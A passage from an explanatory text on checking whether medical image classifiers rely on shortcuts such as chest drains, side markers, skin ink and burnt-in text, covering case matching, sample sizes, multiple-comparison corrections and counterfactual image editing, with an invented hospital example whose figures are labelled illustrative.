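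In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) built training sets in which 75% of images with a pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of the other images did not. They then tested on 100 images, divided equally among the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. A DenseNet-121 trained this way on CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.995 at separating patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain from patients with neither. Its AUROC was only 0.23 at separating patients with an undrained pneumothorax from patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, which means it scored the patient without the disease higher about 77% of the time. Classifiers built on two medical foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90 in the first comparison and 0.57 and 0.64 in the second. Because the researchers planted the bias, these results show that a model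 can learn to rely on drains, but not how strongly a model trained on ordinary hospital data does so.

Most of this evidence concerns research models, and the Siemens prototypes were not on sale. Evaluations of commercial software can include too few pneumothoraces to compare those with a chest drain to those without. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, which tested AI-Rad Companion, 2.0% of cases had a pneumothorax. Sensitivity fell from 70% to 30% in steps of exactly 10 points as the threshold rose, which suggests that there were only about ten pneumothorax cases. A hospital that wants to know whether its own product relies on drains may have to run the test itself.

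### Finding and labelling the images

Few archives record whether an X-ray shows a drain, so the investigator usually starts by searching the radiologists' reports. Reports use many words for the same device and some similar words for different ones. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), the instructions for extracting mentions of chest tubes from reports include a warning not to confuse them with feeding tubes, breathing tubes, or drains placed around the heart. A report can also mention a drain that staff have already removed. The search therefore produces only candidates, and someone has to check each image.

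That person needn't be a radiologist. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers, neither with a medical background, studied guidelines and then independently labelled 3,709 NIH pneumothorax images. They scored each image from 0 (certainly no drain) to 1 (certainly a drain) in steps of 0.25, or marked it as invalid. The resulting dataset, NEATX, keeps the 3,543 images on which both were certain. Leaving out doubtful images makes the labels more reliable but probably removes faint or partly hidden drains, so a model may do better on the remaining images than on ordinary ones.

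The usual measure of agreement between labellers is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people label 200 images and agree on 184, or 92%. If each finds a drain in 30% of the images, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3² + 0.7²), and kappa is 0.81. If each finds a drain in only 5%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.16, because they seldom find drains in the same images. Raw agreement would hide this problem, which matters most for images of drains in patients without a pneumothorax, because such images are rare.

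Cheplygina and colleagues compared their labels for another collection, PadChest, with the existing ones and found a kappa of 0.72 for chest drains and 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes. They consider labels like theirs useful for training but say nobody should use them to claim that one algorithm is better than another. For a challenge set, a reasonable compromise is to have two trained non-experts label every image and a radiologist settle their disagreements and check a sample of the images they agree on. None of them should see the model's scores.

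Software can do some of the searching. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on NEATX images not used in its training. The researchers then used it to label whole collections, and warn that some of the labels may be wrong. The risk is greatest among patients without a pneumothorax. A detector might find every drain but wrongly mark 5% of the images without one. In the invented hospital, about 1% of patients without a pneumothorax have a drain, so out of 10,000 such X-rays the detector would mark 100 correctly and 495 wrongly. Only 17% of the resulting "drain" group would have a drain. If drains really raised the false alarm rate by 40 percentage points, the test would show a rise of only about 7 points.

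Something like this may have affected the MedCLIP study. For patients without a pneumothorax, it took its drain labels from a detector trained on NEATX, whose NIH images all show a pneumothorax. The detector marked 46% of those patients as having a drain, compared with 13% in Rueckel's cohort, where many patients were critically ill. Pedersen and colleagues also found errors in the other direction. Three of five images they examined had a visible drain but a "no drain" label. They present the five as standout examples, so this isn't an estimate of the error rate. A detector is much safer for finding candidates. Looking through 595 marked images to find 100 drains is far less work than looking through 10,000.

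### Matching on size and view

To separate the effect of a drain from the effect of size, the investigator pairs each pneumothorax that has a drain with one of similar size that doesn't, or compares cases with and without drains within size bands. Rueckel and colleagues measured size as the widest gap between the lung and the chest wall, with bands of under 1 cm, 1–2 cm and over 2 cm. The investigator should use the size in the X-ray given to the model, not the size before treatment, because that image is the model's only input.

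Size may differ less between the groups than doctors expect. In Rueckel's study, 75% of the smallest one-sided pneumothoraces had a tube, compared with 78% of the middle group and 72% of the largest. In the dataset Li and colleagues used, tubes were slightly more common in the smallest quarter (77%) than in the largest (71%). This is probably because a working drain shrinks the pneumothorax, so a treated case can look as small as one that never needed treatment. Both datasets weaken the argument that drains only seem to matter because treated cases are larger. In the invented hospital, however, 12 of the 20 untreated cases were small, and only matching can show how much that contributes.

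The comparison should also match X-rays by view. Patients with drains are often in bed, so staff X-ray them from the front while they lie or sit up, which produces a different image from a standing X-ray. Rueckel and colleagues avoided this difference by including only patients lying on their backs. That makes their comparison cleaner but less informative about the man in the emergency department, who was standing. The invented hospital's test uses standing X-rays wherever it can and otherwise compares X-rays taken in the same position.

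Some of the closest matches are X-rays of the same patient. A small pneumothorax sometimes remains after staff remove a drain, and X-rays taken shortly before and after the removal show the same chest with and without a tube. The amount of air can change between the two X-rays, so a radiologist should measure the pneumothorax in both. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, which used CT scans to check how one vendor's software read X-rays, had to assume that the pneumothorax had not changed between the CT scan and the X-ray.

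Matching on too many features can leave hardly any cases, so the investigator should match only on those that affect how visible the pneumothorax is, mainly its size, the patient's position and the image quality. It is usually best to use one image per patient, except in before-and-after pairs, because ten X-rays of one man with an unusual chest aren't ten independent tests.

### How many images the test needs

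Suppose a model's sensitivity is 90% with a drain and 70% without, which averages to 86% if 80% of pneumothoraces have a drain (illustrative figures). To detect the 20-point gap, the investigator needs roughly this many pneumothoraces in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a gap when there isn't one, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a real gap (80% power). The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04 = 58.8, or 59 per group. A slightly different version of the formula gives 62. Halving the gap, with sensitivities of 90% and 80%, more than triples the number of cases needed, to about 197 per group.

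Deliberately selecting pneumothoraces without a drain saves a lot of work. An unselected sample would need about 295 pneumothoraces to include 59 without a drain. If 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, as in the AI-Rad Companion evaluation, finding 295 would require searching nearly 15,000 X-rays.

Fifty-nine cases per group are enough to detect the gap but not to measure it precisely. If the test finds a 20-point gap, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34 points. Finding out whether a drain accounts for most of the errors or only some of them requires more cases. The groups without a pneumothorax need a separate sample size calculation based on the expected false alarm rates.

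### Several comparisons and fresh patients

Testing every hypothesis from an error review at the 5% level raises the risk of false findings. If 20 features have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. With five hypotheses, each p-value has to be below 1%, and detecting the 20-point gap takes 88 cases per group instead of 59. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure described earlier is less strict and suits a long list of candidates. Another option is to name one main hypothesis beforehand and treat the rest as exploratory.

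The sample also has to be large enough for an improvement to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Li and colleagues report that full retraining significantly raised MedImageInsight's sensitivity to small pneumothoraces without tubes from 50% to 72% (p = 0.025). Every improvement they count as significant has this same p-value, apparently because it is the smallest that their five rounds of testing could produce. A Bonferroni correction for eight models would have lowered the significance threshold to about 0.006, which no improvement could have met, however large.

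Statistical correction can't fix a test that reuses the cases that suggested the hypothesis. Suppose a model misreads 10% of images of every kind, and a clustering program divides 800 images into 40 groups of 20. There is an 83% chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 25% or more by luck. The program will report that group as a blind spot, and an investigator who tests it on the same images will find the same high error rate. In 20 new images of the same kind, the error rate would probably be closer to 10%.

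Oakden-Rayner's first drain result has this weakness, because the radiologist noticed the pattern in the same test set that supplied the figures. The hypothesis is convincing because it held up on CheXpert, which has different patients and labellers. A fresh sample should exclude every patient seen during the exploration, even if the images are different. Cheplygina and colleagues followed this rule when they set aside radiologist-labelled images to check their own work and removed all other images of those patients from the set they labelled themselves.

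The hypothetical hospital used 2,000 archive images for its clustering, so it takes its challenge set from different patients and years. It keeps the prediction it wrote down after the error review, which was a gap of at least 30 points among pneumothoraces of the same size.

### When the needed cases are rare

A single hospital may have few patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, or few large pneumothoraces left untreated before the X-ray. Pooling images from several hospitals is the best remedy, as long as each hospital supplies all four groups. If one hospital supplied only cases with drains and another only cases without them, a difference between their scanners could look like an effect of the drain.

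The two groups do not have to be the same size. With sensitivities of 90% and 70%, 50 cases without a drain and about 101 with one give the same 80% power as 59 of each. But with 41 or fewer cases without a drain, no number of the more common cases with a drain would give 80% power.

Comparing scores instead of flags makes better use of a small sample. If there are still too few cases, the investigator should report the gap with its confidence interval and call the result inconclusive. Even with no misses in ten cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Editing images to add or remove a drain is another way to deal with a shortage of cases.

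The invented hospital eventually collects 60 images for each of six groups, with help from two neighbouring hospitals that run the same version of the model. CT scans confirm that the patients in the last row had no pneumothorax. All the figures are illustrative.

| Flagged by the model | Drain | No drain | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pneumothorax | 51 of 60 (85%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 50 points (35 to 65) |
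| Large pneumothorax | 58 of 60 (97%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 22 points (10 to 34) |
| No pneumothorax | 24 of 60 (40%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 30 points (15 to 45) |

Averaged over the two sizes, sensitivity is 36 points higher with a drain, with an interval of 26 to 45. That meets the prediction and is well above the 10 points that would have refuted it. The false alarms show the same pattern, and the CT scans rule out air that a radiologist had missed. Size also matters, since without a drain the model finds 75% of large pneumothoraces but only 35% of small ones. The man's X-ray belongs to the group with the lowest sensitivity, but the table can't show whether a drain in his image would have changed the score. The patients with drains may also have differed in unmatched ways, such as having more monitoring cables on their chests.

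## Testing a hypothesis by changing the image

However carefully an investigator matches patients with and without a chest drain, the two groups may still differ in ways nobody thought of. Editing gets round this. The investigator copies an X-ray, changes one feature in the copy, leaves the rest alone and runs the model on both versions. The edited copy is a counterfactual image. For one patient:

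effect of the drain = score with the drain − score without it

A model can score both the original image and the edited one, and its scores are reproducible, so one pair is enough to show how it responds to that change in that patient. Showing that it responds the same way in general takes many pairs. Doctors can almost never measure a treatment's effect in a single patient this directly, because they can't both treat the patient and leave the same patient untreated, so they run trials on large groups and compare averages.

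The comparison is less reliable if the edit changes more than the feature being tested. For example, if erasing a drain also smudges the lung edge beneath it, either change could explain a drop in the score. Editing also can't show how many real patients a fault affects, because that depends on how common the feature is.

### Masking, cropping and marking the skin

The simplest edit is masking, which means covering the feature with a plain block or a patch that imitates its surroundings. If the score stays the same, it didn't depend on what was covered. A change in the score is harder to interpret. A chest drain often crosses the edge of the collapsed lung, so the block may hide both. The block itself may also affect the score, because the training images probably contained no grey rectangles. Placing a second block of the same size where there is no drain shows how large that effect is.

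Cropping removes everything outside a chosen frame. The software then usually enlarges what is left to the network's fixed input size, so cropping changes the scale as well as the content.

An experiment on skin cancer shows how much difference changing the image can make. Surgeons sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 moles with and without the ink, then made a third set by cropping the ink out. They ran all three sets through a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

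| Photographs | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms. Nobody digitally edited the photographs, so the network can't have been reacting to traces of editing software. However, two photographs of the same mole may differ slightly in angle or lighting.

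The model raised 55 fewer false alarms on the crops than on the marked photographs. It also raised 14 fewer on the crops than on the photographs without ink, so 14 of the 55 probably reflect something else that cropping changed, such as the size of the mole in the frame. Without the ink-free photographs, an investigator would have blamed the ink for all 55.

The AUROC fell only slightly because every mole in the second set had ink, which raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike. In a clinic where only some moles have ink, a marked benign mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma, and the AUROC would fall more. The experiment shows that the network responds to ink. Winkler and colleagues suspect this is because too many of the melanomas in the training set had ink around them, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

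In a follow-up, Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added scale bars, the small rulers that appear in many skin photographs. Four of the bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst one, the network classified every benign lesion as malignant. None of the bars changed sensitivity significantly. Since the effect depended on the bar, an investigator who adds one object and sees no change should try a few other versions before dropping the hypothesis.

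### Swapping side markers and moving shoulders

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained models to detect the disease on chest X-rays, using positive images from one source and negative images from another. The models could then use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained DenseNet-121 models in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites and negative X-rays from the NIH collection. They reported that the models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

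Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources. They also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. DeGrave and colleagues tested both features by editing images. First they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Then they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners. They measured the results in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease.

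| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 |

As a control, the researchers repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. If *r* of *n* random patches have a larger effect than the real edit, then:

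*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

For the positive image, *p* was 0.001, so no random patch lowered the score as much as the marker did. For the other two edits, *p* was 0.005, meaning four of the 1,000 patches had a larger effect.

These p-values compare one patch with others in the same image. They don't show how many patients a marker would affect. Measuring that would require making the same swap in many pairs of X-rays. Even a huge change in the odds may not alter the model's decision. If the model's initial odds of COVID-19 were one in ten million, multiplying them by a million would raise them only to one in ten.

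DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of networks, called a CycleGAN, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks were trained so that converting an image and then converting it back would give something close to the original. The CycleGAN changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but also the side markers and the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 models reliably assigned converted images to their new class. Unlike the marker swap, which changes only the marker, the conversion changes many features at once, so it is better for finding possible causes than for testing one.

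The researchers warn that testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there, such as one based on a difference in the proportion of men among infected patients. These models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News (2021) that clinical use was likely to be rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed at least one of them.

### Counting changed decisions

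If a system returns only "flag" or "no flag", the investigator can count the decisions that an edit reverses. Suppose someone testing another model erases an object from 200 images, with these illustrative results:

| | Flagged after removal | Not flagged after removal |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged before** | 90 | 30 |
| **Not flagged before** | 4 | 76 |

The edit reversed 34 decisions. If the object didn't matter, about half of these should have gone each way. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts, *b* and *c*, are from an even split:

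McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 4)² / 34 = 19.9

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 19.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001. With fewer than about 25 reversals, it is safer to calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, assuming each reversal was equally likely to go either way.

The 166 unchanged images don't affect the test statistic, but they do count in the effect size. The number of flags fell from 120 to 94, a drop of 13 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 18). If the same totals had come from two separate groups of 200 patients, the usual test would have given a statistic of only 6.8 and an interval of 3 to 23 points. Pairing gives a more precise result because most of the variation between patients cancels out.

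McNemar's test also suits other before-and-after comparisons, such as swapping an image's burnt-in text or rewording exam questions. For example, *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* compares two kinds of photograph of the same 350 skin lesions. The network was right on both for 203 lesions, wrong on both for 33, right only on the magnified dermoscopic image for 76 and right only on the ordinary close-up for 38. McNemar's statistic for these counts is 12.7, which is strong evidence that the network does better on dermoscopic images. But the two kinds of photograph differ in magnification, lighting and framing, and we can't tell from this result which of these matters.

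As with real cases, the investigator should also compare scores if the system returns them.

### Generating a counterfactual image

Copying and pasting works for a side marker, but it is a poor way to remove a pneumothorax, since someone has to fill the gap with lung that looks real. Most newer editors use a diffusion model, which is trained on images with random noise added and learns to estimate that noise so that it can be removed. To edit an image, the software adds noise to it and the model removes the noise, guided by a text prompt. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues considered using Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose diffusion model, to add and remove shortcuts. They weren't sure which medical concepts it could represent, and they worried about the memorisation of private data.

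A model trained on X-rays can represent the concepts but may also learn the same shortcuts as the model under test. Drains and pneumothoraces usually occur together, so a generator asked to remove a pneumothorax may remove the drain as well. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, prevent this with two masks, one for the area to edit and one for the area to keep. Their diffusion model, trained on 487,680 chest X-rays, edits an image as follows:

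1. Add noise to the X-ray in stages and store every stage, so that the software can recover the original.
2. Remove the noise stage by stage. Inside the edit mask, follow the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest X-ray. Outside it, use no prompt.
3. After each stage, restore the area inside the keep mask from the stored copy.
4. Discard the result if the change in the image doesn't match the change in its description closely enough.

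In step 2, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. The software exaggerates the difference to make sure that the disease goes:

noise to remove = estimate without prompt + 15 × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The area outside both masks can change slightly, which avoids a visible seam around the edit.

*RadEdit* removed pneumothoraces from X-rays while keeping the drains. The real test set had only 16 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, and editing produced 628. The paper tested two classifiers. One was trained on an ordinary dataset in which nearly every patient with a drain had a pneumothorax. The other was more robust and had also been trained to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain.

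| Accuracy | Real test images | Drain kept, pneumothorax removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Sturdier classifier | 93.7% | 81.7% |

None of the edited images should show a pneumothorax, so 17.9% accuracy means the ordinary classifier raised a false alarm on 82% of them. The drain, or something else the edit left in place, was usually enough to trigger one. The sturdier classifier still raised false alarms on 18%, perhaps because it relies slightly on drains or because some edits left part of the pneumothorax behind.

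Pérez-García and colleagues also tested COVID-19 models like those in the DeGrave study. They removed the signs of disease from the lungs but kept the side markers and other features of the source. When a model had been trained on positive and negative images from different sources, its accuracy fell from 99.1% on the real images to 5.5% on the edited ones. A model trained on images from a single source scored 74.4% and 76.0%. The marker swap showed that the source's features could raise or lower a score, and this experiment shows that they can be enough for a positive result without signs of disease.

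*RadEdit* needs someone to outline the disease, and often the drain too, on each image. Cooke and colleagues, whose own editor is described below, discuss two alternatives that need no outlines. BiomedJourney follows written instructions but sometimes adds things nobody asked for. PRISM can edit only the findings labelled in the CheXpert collection, and its developers judged the edits by whether a classifier's output changed, which is a weak check for an investigator trying to find out whether a classifier can be trusted.

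### How RoentMod adds a finding

Many chest X-ray models report several findings at once, and such a model might take a different kind of shortcut, raising its score for one disease because it has detected another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for this shortcut with *RoentMod*, which adds a single finding to a normal X-ray so that investigators can see which other scores change.

RoentMod combines RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to chest X-rays and their reports, with Stable Diffusion's image-to-image method, which starts from an existing picture instead of pure noise. It needs no further training. RoentMod adds a moderate amount of noise to the patient's X-ray, and RoentGen removes the noise while following a short prompt such as "right pleural effusion", meaning fluid beside the right lung. Enough of the original image remains to preserve the general anatomy.

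The strength setting, from 0 to 1, determines how far the image can change, and the guidance setting determines how closely the edit follows the prompt. A radiologist reviewed 100 combinations on five X-rays, and the researchers chose a strength of 0.4 and a guidance of 4 (the paper prints the two values in the opposite order, apparently by mistake). An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

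To check the edits, the researchers added eight findings, one at a time, to 100 normal X-rays. Two readers (a radiologist and a radiology resident, according to the results section) each examined 400 of the resulting 800 images without seeing the prompts. They saw the requested finding in 89% of images for pneumonia, 92% for an enlarged heart, 93% for pleural effusion, 97% for oedema (fluid in the lungs), and 99% for both hernia and lung mass. The rate was only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped those two findings from the later tests.

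The readers judged 93% of the images realistic, but that figure may be too high. The realism scores came from optional written comments, so an image apparently counted as realistic unless a reader remarked otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that they included no real X-rays for comparison, which makes the 93% hard to judge. If the readers had called 5% of real X-rays artificial, for example, it would look excellent.

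RoentMod also adds findings that weren't requested, which is a more serious problem. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images with added oedema, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35–50% of images with each of the other added findings. RoentMod has no keep mask to prevent this.

The researchers also measured how well RoentMod preserved the rest of the anatomy, using a distance between image features where smaller means more similar. With one common feature extractor, the median distance between an original and its copy with an enlarged heart was 157. It was 138 between two real X-rays of a patient who later developed an enlarged heart, and 211 between an original and an edited X-ray of someone else. With a second extractor, edited copies and real follow-ups were about equally far from the originals for most findings. With a third,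 the edited copies were much closer.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that RoentMod preserves anatomy about as well as a real follow-up X-ray. That is a low standard for a causal test, because the follow-ups were taken up to two years later, when the patient's position, weight and X-ray machine may have changed. A counterfactual image should be far closer to its original than a follow-up X-ray is.

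### The shortcuts RoentMod exposed

The researchers tested four public models by comparing their outputs for normal X-rays with their outputs for copies to which RoentMod had added one of the six remaining findings. The models' probabilities weren't directly comparable, so the researchers converted each one to its percentile among that model's probabilities for the whole collection.

In all four models, adding one finding also changed the scores for others. ElixrB, a foundation model from Google, was the most affected. Its scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when RoentMod added a different finding. Ark+, another foundation model, was the least affected overall, but an added lung mass still raised its other scores by 20 to 58 points. A model trained only on NIH images was less affected than a similar one trained on four collections.

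Some of these changes may be correct. If RoentMod adds an enlarged heart along with a pleural effusion, a good model should detect both. The researchers allowed for this by comparing the models' outputs with how often the readers had seen each combination. Percentiles can also make a small change look large. If most scores for hernia are close to zero, a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 might move an image up by 50 percentile points and still be far too low to cause a false positive.

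A larger weakness is that the researchers compared real X-rays with generated ones. If the models react to something RoentMod does to every image, such as a slight change in texture, many scores could rise whatever the prompt. Different findings produced different changes, which suggests that texture isn't the whole explanation, but it could account for part of the general rise. RoentMod's tests also didn't include pneumothorax or chest drains, so they can't help the invented hospital choose between its two hypotheses.

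### What retraining changed

Cooke and colleagues then trained a new DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic images. For the synthetic images, RoentGen generated normal X-rays and RoentMod added findings to them. The researchers couldn't tell which of these images contained unrequested findings, so they used the rates at which readers had seen those findings as labels. For example, if readers had seen oedema in 46% of images with an added enlarged heart, each such image received an oedema label of 0.46.

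The table shows how the new model's AUROC differed from that of an existing model trained only on real NIH images.

| Change in AUROC | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Oedema | +0.19 | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Pleural effusion | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Pneumonia | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Hernia | +0.11 | +0.21 | +0.11 | not tested |
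| Lung mass | +0.06 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The abstract gives the improvement in internal testing as 3–19%, which matches the results on NIH images but not those on MIMIC-CXR, the collection used to train RoentGen. On PadChest and CheXpert, which neither the new model nor RoentGen had seen, most of the gains were small, and Ark+ did better than the new model on nearly every finding. The gains on NIH images may be understated because the older model had probably trained on some of the test images.

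The gains may not have come from removing shortcuts. On the NIH test images, the largest gains were for oedema and hernia, the rarest of the six findings in that collection (268 and 191 of 64,628 images). Thousands of extra examples of a rare disease could improve a model whether or not it had relied on a shortcut. Training the same network on the same real images, plus synthetic images that weren't edited copies of one another, would help to separate the two explanations.

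When the researchers repeated the RoentMod test on the new model, most of the changes in other scores disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was trained on 136,000 images made with the same tools and would have learnt to ignore their quirks. The model also developed a new fault. Because RoentMod had added only one finding to each training image, the model tended to score the other findings too low whenever one was present, and hospital patients often have several at once.

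### Checking for traces of the edit

The main objection to all these tests is that the model may be responding to the edit itself. Pasting can leave a hard edge, and a generator can invisibly change the fine grain of an image. Cooke and colleagues list invisible changes among RoentMod's limitations.

Pérez-García and colleagues show how much a faulty edit can distort a test. They added oedema to healthy X-rays and measured how well a model outlined the lungs, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the original outline. The model scored 95.5 on the real images and 93.9 on images edited with *RadEdit*. It scored about 80 on images edited with LANCE, an earlier editor that uses no masks, mainly because LANCE had moved the edges of the lungs. An investigator who used only LANCE would have wrongly concluded that the model outlines lungs poorly when oedema is present.

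A sham edit is the most direct check. It puts the image through the same process without changing the feature in question. If the real edit erases a drain, the sham erases a strip of the same length and shape beside it. If a generator adds a disease, the sham runs the same generator at the same strength with a prompt for a normal X-ray. Then:

effect of the feature = change after the real edit − change after the sham edit

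The random patches in the DeGrave study worked much like a sham edit, since each had the same size and kind of edges as a marker. A stricter sham would have swapped markers between two positive images, to show that the marker's style mattered and not just the insertion of a new marker.

It also helps to test both adding a drain and erasing one. Traces of editing would probably push the score the same way in both cases, so if adding drains raises scores and erasing them lowers scores, the traces alone are unlikely to explain the changes.

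It also helps to run the same edited images through a second model. In the *RadEdit* experiments, a more robust classifier reached 81.7% accuracy on the edited images, which shows that they weren't hopelessly unrealistic. The ordinary classifier may still have responded to traces of the editing, because two networks can respond to different things.

A network can also detect traces that people can't see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors trained to recognise particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. The researchers applied them to a mixture of real X-rays and synthetic ones from RoentGen. If a detector's AUROC for separating the two kinds is clearly different from 0.5, the property it detects differs between them and could mislead a model. The investigator would still need a sham edit to find out whether it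 does.

Radiologists should check the edited images for visible errors. They need to see edited and untouched images mixed together, without knowing which is which, and report whether the pneumothorax is still there and the same size as before. *RadEdit*'s automatic filter cannot replace this check because it relies on another model that may have its own biases.

The last step is to check whether real patients show the same pattern. Pérez-García and colleagues had only 16 suitable X-rays in their test set, too few to establish this, but Rueckel and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in other models on real X-rays. Real cases can differ in ways that weren't matched, and edited images can contain traces of the editing, so a result that appears in both is much less likely to be due to either problem.

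The invented hospital now edits its real X-rays of small pneumothoraces. It pastes drains from other patients into the 60 X-rays without a drain and erases the drains from the 60 that have one. Each of these edits has a matching sham edit, and a radiologist confirms that the edge of the lung is unchanged. All the figures are illustrative.

| Edit to small pneumothoraces | Flagged before | Flagged after |
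|---|---|---|
| Drain added | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Sham: patch without a drain added | 21 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Drain erased | 51 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
| Sham: strip beside the drain erased | 51 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Adding a drain raised sensitivity by 42 points and erasing one lowered it by 40, while the sham edits changed it by less than two. The gap in sensitivity between the two groups of real patients was 50 points. The remaining 8 to 10 points could come from monitoring cables or imperfect edits, or from chance, since each estimate is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

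Pasting a drain into the man's X-ray raises its score from 0.08 to 0.64, while the sham patch raises it only to 0.09. The model would therefore have flagged him if he had already been treated, though not necessarily because it detected his collapsed lung. When the hospital pastes the same drains into 60 X-rays of patients without a pneumothorax, the number of false alarms rises from 6 to 23.

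## Testing for burnt-in text and patient demographics

Drains explain most, but not all, of the invented hospital's gap in sensitivity, and an X-ray contains other information unrelated to air around the lung. Some machines write the patient's name, age or sex into the pixels. A model could learn a patient's sex from an "F" in the corner or infer it from the shape of the chest. Either way, its sensitivity might differ between men and women, so the two explanations are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Covering the corner removes the letter without changing the anatomy.

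### Finding the writing

The investigator runs text-recognition software over a few thousand images at full size. The software can miss small, faint or sideways writing, so someone should also look through a random sample of the images in which it found none. If a sample of 300 contains no writing, the true share of such images with writing is probably below 1%, because the upper limit of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. Averaging several hundred images from one machine also helps, because the anatomy blurs while writing that always appears in the same place stands out.

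The file's DICOM header is also worth checking because it has a field for whether the pixels contain identifying text, though the field can be missing or wrong. The header also gives the patient's age and sex, which can be compared with anything the software has read. Some files store text in a separate layer that viewing software draws over the image. Radiologists see this text, but it isn't part of the input to a network that receives only the pixels.

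The investigator then repeats the search on the resized image that the network receives. If the software reduces an X-ray from 2,500 pixels wide to 512, letters 20 pixels tall shrink to about 4 pixels, which is too small to read. They still leave a bright smudge, which may be enough for the network to tell two machines apart if only one prints text. Most diagnostic networks cannot read text and can only associate its shape with a label, but models that answer exam questions about images can read text that is legible.

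### Masking, swapping and scrambling

If the network's input does contain writing, four edits help to show whether the writing matters and why.

| Edit | What it does | What a change in score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Fills the text area to match its surroundings | The model uses something in that area |
| Blank patch (control) | Covers an equal area elsewhere and leaves the text alone | The model reacts to patches |
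| Swap | Replaces the text with another patient's | The model uses the content, such as age or sex |
| Scramble | Shuffles the characters but keeps their place and style | The model uses the content |

Suppose masking the text lowers a score from 0.62 to 0.31, while the other three edits leave it near 0.60. The model then depends on the presence of text in that corner, perhaps because the text identifies the machine, but not on the patient's age or sex. If swapping "F" for "M" also changes the score, the model depends on the text's content too. The swap also needs a sham edit as a control, replacing the text with that of another patient of the same age and sex.

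### Text and calipers in ultrasound

Some of the clearest evidence on burnt-in text comes from ultrasound scans of unborn babies. The sonographer freezes the image, adds a text label, and places calipers, small markers at the ends of whatever is being measured. The text and calipers differ between views of the head, abdomen and thigh bone. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise these views from 2,830 images, all with text and calipers. They also trained versions of the network on the same images with the marks removed in six ways, two of which appear below.

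| Accuracy | Marked images | Unmarked, same database | Unmarked, another country |
|---|---|---|---|
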